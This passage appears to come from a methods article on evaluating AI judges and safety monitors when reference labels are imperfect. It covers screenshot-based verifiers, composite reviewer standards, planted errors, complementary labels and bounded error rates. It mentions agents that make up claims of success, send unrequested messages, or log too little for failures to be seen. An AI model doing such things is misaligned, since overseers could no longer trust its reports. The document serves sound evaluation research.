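|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
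| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 a lot and made three of the open-weight models worse. Those three also opened the fewest screenshots in this table, which suggests they often gave a verdict before finding the decisive moment. But the comparison changes several things at once, including image size and the software that runs the judge. Qwen 3.6 27B scored between 51% and 72% as an agentic judge, depending only on which of three programs ran it.

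The researchers chose the hardest cases by testing three other open-weight models as agentic judges. One was from the Qwen family, which could have made the set unusually hard for Qwen's agentic judges. That probably isn't the main reason Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, because it also did slightly worse with them on the easier cases (93.6%, against 96.0% without), while GPT-5.5 again did better with tools.

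Judges with similar balanced accuracy can report very different success rates. GPT-5.5 with tools accepted 72% of the successful recordings and rejected 90% of the failures. Qwen 3.6 27B without tools accepted 94% and rejected 62%. If an agent succeeded half the time, the first judge would report a success rate of 41% and the second 66%.

In a separate test, a judge given the instruction and the list of actions, but no screenshots, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. Given only the instruction and the last screenshot, it did no better than chance (49.1%). The end of a run often doesn't show what went wrong earlier, such as an unrequested message to the whole staff.

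### Separating the work from the result

Even with excellent evidence, a judge will disagree with the labels if it defines success differently from the labellers. Suppose an agent finds the right product, but the shop requires a login that the user never supplied. Some labellers would call this a success because the agent did everything it could, while others would call it a failure because the user still has no product.

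*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives such a run two scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task, without penalizing it for obstacles outside its control. The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The agent at the login page gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

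Their verifier writes its criteria before it is given anything from the agent's run, because a model that writes and applies the criteria together tends to fit them to what the agent did. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the few most relevant ones for each. Unlike a written extract, this shortens the record without rewriting it. The verifier also scores the run once from the agent's actions alone and once with the screenshots, since a difference between the two scores may reveal a claim that the agent made up.

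Outside annotators labelled 106 runs. The verifier wrongly accepted 8% of the runs whose outcome the annotators considered a failure, while two older judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, accepted 60% and 40%. Part of that gap comes from the underlying model. The older judges' false acceptance rates fell to 28% and 26% when the researchers gave them GPT-5.2, the model the verifier uses. The verifier also rejected 31% of successes, but it agreed with the annotators much more closely (kappa 0.58) than the older judges did with the same model (0.36 and 0.31).

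The researchers also checked an existing benchmark, AgentRewardBench, whose labels come from expert annotators. One expert re-examined 30 runs labelled as successes and considered eight of them failures (27%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 44%). In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had opened one with a phone screenshot. The sample contained only "success" labels, so it can't show whether the benchmark's overall success rate is too high.

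### Combining several references

If no single reference is good enough, evaluators can combine several into what medical researchers call a composite reference standard. The rule for combining them determines which errors remain.

Suppose three reviewers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, their errors are independent, and 2% of transcripts contain misbehaviour. The last column shows how a monitor with a true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99% would score against each reference if its errors are also independent of the reviewers'.

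| A transcript counts as bad if | Sensitivity of the reference | Specificity of the reference | Failure rate it gives | Monitor's measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone, flags it | 80% | 95% | 6.5% | 23% |
| Any of the three flags it | 99.2% | 85.7% | 16.0% | 12% |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 99.3% | 2.5% | 65% |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 99.99% | 1.0% | 89% |

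The "any positive" rule misses almost no failures, but it includes everyone's false alarms, which outnumber the real failures when failures are rare. The "all positive" rule misses almost half the failures, but it estimates the monitor's sensitivity almost correctly because the cases it labels as bad really are bad. If half the transcripts were bad, the "all positive" rule would do more harm, because the monitor's specificity would appear to be 70%, compared with 98% under "any positive".

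The step-by-step monitors that Tian and colleagues tested labelled a whole task malicious if they flagged it at any point. This "any positive" rule can be easy to overlook. If a monitor has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless ten-step tasks.

Independence is unlikely in practice. The failures that all three reviewers flag will mostly be blatant ones, which the monitor also finds easily, so its sensitivity on them will overstate its sensitivity to failures in general. Other failures escape everyone. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in scientific papers and had six models look for them using the same reviewing program. The best model found 71.6% of the errors, and the six together found 83.3%. If the models' misses had been independent, they would together have found about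 99%, given their individual rates.

A composite is more useful if its parts draw on different evidence, such as the agent's log, its screenshots and the files it left behind.

An expert panel can weigh the evidence case by case, but its members may influence one another, and the judge's verdict may influence them all. Rosset and colleagues measured the verdict's influence. At least two annotators labelled each of the 106 runs, and a third broke ties. The annotators first worked without the verifier's verdict, then saw its reasoning and could change their answers. They changed 16.6% of their judgements on outcome, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Agreement between the verifier and the annotators, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

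Many of these changes were probably real corrections. One annotator admitted crediting an agent with finding services that never appeared in the screenshots, because they sounded normal for that kind of shop. But some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The higher kappa therefore shouldn't count as evidence of the verifier's accuracy. The researchers kept the first set of labels, so readers can at least compare it with the second.

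### Planting known errors

Evaluators who plant errors know where those errors are, so they can measure a judge's sensitivity without asking anyone to find them first. Nguyen and colleagues planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields. A program picked out equations, proofs and paragraphs, and one model rewrote some of them to introduce a mistake, such as a reversed sign or a confusion of cause and effect. A second model discarded changes that looked like typos or weren't wrong. An AI reviewer got credit for an error if it quoted the altered passage and a model judged that its explanation matched the planted mistake.

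One of the researchers audited 40 of the planted errors and found that 33 were valid (82.5%), two weren't errors and five were ambiguous. The sample had ten errors of each type, although the types weren't equally common. Weighting the results by how common each type was puts the valid share at about 80%.

Invalid errors could make a reviewer's score too low or too high. Suppose 17.5% of the planted errors are invalid. If the best reviewer, which scored 71.6%, flagged none of them, it would have found 87% of the valid errors (0.716 / 0.825). If it flagged all of them, perhaps because the altered text looked odd, it would have found only 66% of the valid ones.

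Even valid planted errors may differ from natural ones. The second model kept a change only if it contradicted something else in the paper or was clearly bad methodology, so someone with only the paper could in principle detect every error. A real paper may contain an incorrectly recorded measurement that nothing in the text reveals. Models also wrote and filtered the errors, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge may be the kind that models detect most easily. The altered papers had a median of 46 planted errors, probably far more than most published papers contain.

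A second experiment gives some evidence about natural weaknesses. The researchers paired strong and weak conference papers, classified by citations, awards and reviewers' scores, and tested whether the program made more comments on the weaker one. With GPT-5.5, which had found the most planted errors, it did so in 83% of pairs, counting ties as half. This was the best result, but the order of the other models changed. Grok-4.1-Fast came second at 80% despite finding only 52.6% of the planted errors, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had found 55.8% but scored only 60% here. The number of comments is a crude measure and the confidence intervals are wide, but the change in order is a reason not to rank reviewers by planted errors alone.

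Planted errors also can't show how many of a reviewer's other comments are wrong, since a comment on an unaltered passage may point out a natural error. In a public trial of the program, users disliked 283 comments, and a model classified 109 of these as false positives. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these counts don't give a false-alarm rate. Random checks of unflagged passages would still be needed to find natural errors of kinds that nobody thought to plant.

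*AgentHorizon* plants its failures less intrusively, by changing the instruction and leaving the recording alone. To test whether the failures stood out for any reason besides the mismatch, the researchers hid the instruction from a judge. The judge accepted almost every recording, whether or not it matched the instruction, and its balanced accuracy was 49%. Any evaluator who plants errors could use this check. If a judge can pick out the planted cases without the information that makes them wrong, it is detecting signs of the editing.

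Failures were easier to guarantee than successes. Reviewers kept all 850 mismatched pairs, but only 523 of the 850 recordings matched with their own instruction, because they could not resolve their doubts about the rest. Lù and colleagues also point out that the failures in their data are all near misses by competent people. Agents fail in other ways, such as crashing or repeating the same step, and a judge's sensitivity to those failures could be quite different.

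### Asking experts what they can rule out

Sometimes nobody available knows the right answer, but people can still say that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments, called complementary labels.

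Each question has K options, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the right answer is in that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" rules out one option, which is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones because the specialist was chosen at random.

Let A be the model's accuracy. The model never picks the ruled-out option when it is right. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out. If r is the rate at which the model picks the ruled-out option, then

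r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and therefore

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

Suppose specialists rule out one of four options on each of 300 questions, and the model picks the ruled-out option 30 times. Then r is 10% and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. About 90 of the model's answers are wrong, but the evaluator can identify only 30 of them.

A complementary label contains less information than a full one. The variance of the estimate from n labels is (A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n, so the margin here is about 10 points, compared with 5 points for 300 full labels. To match the precision of full labels, the evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels, which is about 3.9 times in this example. Yin and colleagues also had a model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, and it was right only about a fifth of the time. At 20% accuracy, the evaluator would need 71 times as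 many labels.

The "yes" answers partly offset this drawback. With 400 questions and four options, about 100 specialists would say yes and 300 would say no. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a margin of about 7 points, even though each specialist answered only one yes-or-no question.

The researchers tested the method on benchmarks with known answers, simulating the specialists' replies. On medical exam questions, estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 92.7% for GPT-5-nano, the same as its accuracy on the full set. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the average estimate was 77%, compared with 78% on the full set, but individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 8 points. Because the simulated specialists never made mistakes, these results confirm the mathematics but give little evidence of how real specialists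 would perform.

Real specialists could bias the estimate in two ways. If they choose which options to rule out, they may pick the absurd ones, which the model also avoids. If this halves r in the four-option example, the estimated accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. Specialists may also reject a case that does belong to their field. If they do this 10% of the time, about 3% of the ruled-out options are actually correct, and the estimate falls from 70% to 64%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A specialist working from a summary that omits the decisive symptom would often make this mistake.

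The method also needs a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form, for example by asking each engineer whether a fault comes from their component. If the fault arises from two components working badly together, every engineer may truthfully answer no, and the list contains no right answer for the model to pick.

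## Reporting a range when error rates are unknown

The methods so far all need someone who can see at least part of the truth. Sometimes nobody can, perhaps because the photographs are gone and only the captions remain. The evaluator then can't measure how often the judge is wrong, but may still be able to set limits on its error rates and use them to calculate a range for the true score. Economists call this approach partial identification.

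### From limits on the judge to limits on the score

If a judge passes 65% of a system's answers and its error rates are unknown, the share of answers that are right could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Every answer could be wrong if the judge passes 65% of wrong answers, and every answer could be right if it passes 65% of right answers.

Now suppose the evaluator is confident that the judge passes between 85% and 95% of right answers (its sensitivity) and rejects between 70% and 90% of wrong ones (its specificity). Each pair of values gives a true rate through the Rogan–Gladen formula, and the extremes come from the most lenient and the strictest judge:

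lowest true rate = (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54

highest true rate = (0.65 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.75 = 0.73

So between 54% and 73% of the answers are right. Nothing in the data makes the midpoint a better estimate than any other value in the range. Collecting more verdicts won't narrow this range, but having too few widens it. With 1,000 verdicts, the pass rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 68%, which widens the range to roughly 49% to 77%.

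*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) used this kind of calculation to estimate how many people had COVID-19 early in the pandemic. The test's sensitivity can vary from place to place, as long as it stays within the limits. Stoye's simplest bounds also allow for people nobody tested, by assuming that none of them were infected for the lower bound and that all of them were for the upper bound. An evaluator can treat missing verdicts the same way. If the judge gave no usable verdict on 10% of the answers and passed 65% of the rest, the range becomes 48% to 76%.

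Stoye shows that setting limits on how often a verdict is right can build the answer into the assumptions, even though such limits may seem easier to set. Suppose an evaluator assumes that between 60% and 90% of the outputs a monitor doesn't flag are fine. Even if the monitor flags nothing, the estimated failure rate can't fall below 10%. If it flags 10% of outputs, all correctly, the assumption implies that it catches only 22% to 53% of failures, which the evaluator may not have meant to claim.

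The data can sometimes rule out part of an assumed range. If a judge is better than chance and passes 88% of answers, its sensitivity can't be 85%, because it would then pass only 85% even if every answer were right.

### The limits must include what the record leaves out

An evaluator who has watched a judge compare answers with captions may know quite well how often the judge misreads them. But a range based on that experience doesn't account for errors in the captions themselves.

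Suppose the limits above account only for the judge misreading the captions. Then 54% to 73% is the share of answers that a perfect reader of the captions would pass. Suppose also that the captions never make a right answer look wrong, but expose only 70% to 100% of the wrong ones. At the low end, a perfect reader would reject 46% of the answers. If those are only 70% of the wrong ones, 66% of all answers are wrong, so the range for the true rate widens to 34% to 73%. To cover both sources of error, the lower limit on the judge's specificity should have been about 50%, not 70%.

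COVID tests had a similar problem. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, notes that laboratory PCR tests almost always detect the virus if it is in the sample. They still miss infections when the swab picks up no virus. A rapid test on a swab from the same part of the body will probably miss the same patients.

Measuring one test's errors seems to require another test with known errors, so Obradović also considers where credible limits can come from. Laboratory samples with known contents help, as do autopsies and patients' responses to treatment. For an AI judge, planted errors are like the laboratory samples, and a customer's complaint months later is a little like the autopsy. Neither covers everything a record might omit, so the limits should be wider than the planted errors alone suggest.

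Adding more judges is a poor substitute for this outside evidence because they may share the same errors. The bounds in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) therefore rely on error rates validated outside the panel of judges.

### Limits on a monitor's accuracy

The same reasoning applies when the monitor is the index test and the record is the reference standard. Most corrections for an imperfect reference give a single answer, including six of the seven that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found in their 2019 review. The exception is a method by Emerson and colleagues. Obradović extends that method to give the narrowest possible limits on sensitivity and specificity without assuming anything about whether the two tests make the same mistakes.

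In the earlier example, the agent's logs listed 60% of the failures. The standard correction left the monitor's estimated sensitivity at 90%, but the true value was 54%. Obradović's formula gives exactly 54% because the monitor flagged nothing outside the listed failures. An evaluator who knew only that the logs listed between 50% and 80% of the failures would get a range of 45% to 72%, which at least excludes 90%.

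The range can also be very wide. For the monitor scored against reviewers who labelled 100,000 transcripts, the standard correction, which assumes independent errors, gave a sensitivity of 90%. Without that assumption, the same table is consistent with any sensitivity from 0% to 93%, even if the reviewers' error rates are known exactly. The monitor and the reviewers both flagged 1,460 transcripts, but the reviewers wrongly flagged 1,960 good ones, so all the shared flags could be false alarms. That is very unlikely, but ruling it out requires knowing how the two make mistakes. If the evaluator thinks the monitor misses at least half of the bad transcripts that the reviewers miss, perhaps because both read the same summaries, the upper limit falls to 83%.

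Obradović applied the method to the trial behind the US authorization of a widely used rapid COVID test. Measured against PCR, the test missed 15.4% of infections. If PCR itself detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%, a narrow range that lies above the published figure.

### Boundedly bad judges

Limits on the judge's error rates can also help when there are some trusted labels but too few to measure the judge well. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine a small calibration sample with a much larger set of outputs that have only the judge's verdicts. They use maximum likelihood, a standard technique, to find the failure rate and the judge's detection and false-alarm rates that make all these data most probable. To this they add a restriction that the judge's error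 rates must fall within set limits.

The limits come from the human labels. Suppose people label 50 outputs and find 10 failures. If the judge flagged eight of those failures and four of the 40 good outputs, the method would restrict the detection rate to roughly 60% to 88% and the false-alarm rate to roughly 6% to 18%. These are 75% intervals, so each will miss the true value about one time in four. They are meant to stop a small sample from pulling the estimate towards implausible values, but they don't guarantee that the answer lies in any particular range.

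Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe replies from a chatbot. It reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and set separate limits for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

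If the limits exclude the judge's real error rates, the estimate is biased, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. When failures are rare, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the estimate more than an equal error in the assumed detection rate. Suppose 5% of outputs are failures, and the judge catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so it flags 13.5% of outputs. If there are so many verdicts that the human labels barely affect the estimate, an evaluator who fixed the false-alarm rate at 8% would estimate a failure rate of 7.6%. An evaluator who used the correct false-alarm rate but fixed the detection rate at 78% would estimate 5.1%.

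Like the earlier corrections, the method can't make up for labellers who saw only captions.

### When the ranking survives

Many evaluators care less about the scores than about which system is better, and they can sometimes rank systems even when they can't determine the scores. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) work out when this is possible without any trusted labels.

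Suppose the judge passes 65% of system A's answers and 60% of system B's. With the limits used earlier, A's true rate is between 54% and 73% and B's is between 46% and 67%. These ranges overlap, but they allow for the judge being lenient with one system and strict with the other. If the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, which Vossler and colleagues call constancy, and the judge is better than chance, then A's true rate is higher. The true gap is then the measured gap divided by Youden's index, which is between 5.9 and 9.1 points.

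This works because the judge has only two verdicts. Its pass rate would have one value if every answer were wrong and a higher value if every answer were right. Each system's pass rate falls between these values, and a better system's is always closer to the higher one, whatever the two values are. Judges may also treat their own answers differently from those of other systems. Vossler and colleagues prove that the ranking can still be recovered in that case with at least two judges and four systems.

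Constant error rates are no longer enough when a judge uses three grades, such as 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a partly right one and 2 for a right one.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives 0, 1, 2 | 10%, 75%, 15% | 30%, 40%, 30% |
| True average if the judge is always right | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| True average if it marks half of the right answers as partly right | 1.20 | 1.30 |

In the last row, 30% of A's answers and 60% of B's are right, but the judge gave full marks to only half of those right answers. It treated both systems the same way and never confused wrong answers with better ones. Its grades fit both rows equally well, so they can't show which system is better. Geometrically, the line has become a triangle, and the same points can fit inside triangles of different shapes but rank differently in each.

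Some rankings on three grades are less fragile, because if one system gets mostly 0s and another mostly 2s, their order is hardly in doubt. Vossler and colleagues therefore built a Bayesian model that lets an evaluator gradually relax the assumption of constancy and see whether the ranking changes. They tried it on five benchmarks. On three of them (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH), two deliberately weak judges graded 19 models.

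| Benchmark | Correlation with the original ranking after relaxing constancy | True ranks inside the model's 95% intervals | True ranks inside bootstrap intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | above 0.95 | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 0.77 | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH (competition maths) | 0.86 | 74% | 37% |
| SummEval (summaries) | above 0.95 | 92% | 73% |
| MTBench (conversations) | above 0.95 | 100% | 100% |

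Changing the assumed quality of the judges made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99 throughout. The number of grades didn't determine stability either, since MMLU-Pro, which uses right-or-wrong scoring, was the least stable. Many models had similar scores on Omni-MATH, so small changes in the judges' assumed behaviour could reorder them, while the models on MTBench were well separated.

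The main benefit of the Bayesian approach was more realistic intervals. Bootstrap intervals account only for the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions, and on four of the benchmarks they missed many of the true ranks. The Bayesian intervals were wider, though on Omni-MATH they still missed about a quarter of the true ranks. The true ranks for Omni-MATH are less reliable, because they came from a model judge that had the reference solutions. The Bayesian rankings were only slightly better than a simple average of the judges' scores, and on GPQA they were slightly worse (0.916 against 0.922). A stable ranking can still be wrong, since stability here means agreement with the model's own starting point.

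### A record that hides more about one system

A judge can treat every record the same way and still violate constancy. Suppose agent X explains each step in its log, while agent Y runs long scripts and logs little. X fails on 20% of tasks and Y on 30%. The judge reads the logs perfectly, but they contain evidence of 90% of X's failures and only half of Y's.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
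| True failure rate | 20% | 30% |
| Judge's sensitivity to failures | 90% | 50% |
| Measured failure rate | 18% | 15% |

Y now looks better than X. The theorem for two verdicts doesn't apply, because the judge's sensitivity differs between X and Y when measured against what the agents did. Every other judge that reads these logs will make the same error.

An evaluator who suspects that the logs reveal a smaller share of Y's failures than of X's can calculate how large the difference would have to be to reverse the measured order. If the logs contain no false failures, the order is correct only if the share they reveal for Y is at least 83% of the share for X (15 / 18, the ratio of the measured failure rates). If the evaluator can say only that the logs reveal between 50% and 90% of each agent's failures, X's true failure rate is between 20% and 36% and Y's is between 17% and 30%, so either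 agent could be better.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting this kind of uncertainty as a set of possible ranks for each system, here "first or second" for both. It advises correcting a score only where the calibration sample covers the system in question and the judge is informative, and otherwise reporting a range. The full procedure still needs testing on real agents with live judges.

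### What readers need to work out their own range

Readers may disagree with an evaluator's limits, so a report should let them substitute their own. Two kinds of guideline from medical research help with this. The STARD list, by Bossuyt and colleagues, has 30 items for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items for tests that use AI. People reviewing such studies use the QUADAS tools to judge the risk of bias. The latest version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, its users first describe the ideal study for their question and later assess each accuracy estimate for bias.

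The table adapts the most relevant items to a judged evaluation.

| What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| How many outputs the judge passed, rejected and gave no usable verdict on | Calculate the range, including the effect of missing verdicts |
| What the judge received, who or what wrote it, and from what evidence | Set limits on what the record leaves out |
| Whether the records differ between systems in length, source or detail | Decide whether a ranking can rely on constancy |
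| Counts of the judge's verdicts against any trusted labels, separately for each system | Estimate the error rates and their uncertainty |
| How the evaluator chose the labelled outputs | Weight the sample, or reject it |
| What the labellers saw, including whether they saw the judge's verdicts | Tell whether the labels test the record or only the judge's reading of it |
| The limits assumed for each error rate, with reasons | Replace them and recalculate |

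Comparing two agents with different logs requires extra checks. In *QUADAS-C*, the version for studies that compare tests, Yang, Mallett and colleagues have reviewers check whether every test was judged against the same reference standard and whether the amount of missing data, and the reasons for it, were similar. These checks apply directly to agents. Of 238 medical reviews published in 2017 that compared tests, only two had planned or carried out an assessment of bias in the comparison itself.

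A checklist alone may not change reporting much. Bossuyt and colleagues report that, after the first STARD list appeared in 2003, studies included an average of only 1.4 more of its items. For an AI evaluation, reporting just the counts of verdicts and a few complete examples of what the judge received would let readers attempt most of the calculations in this section.
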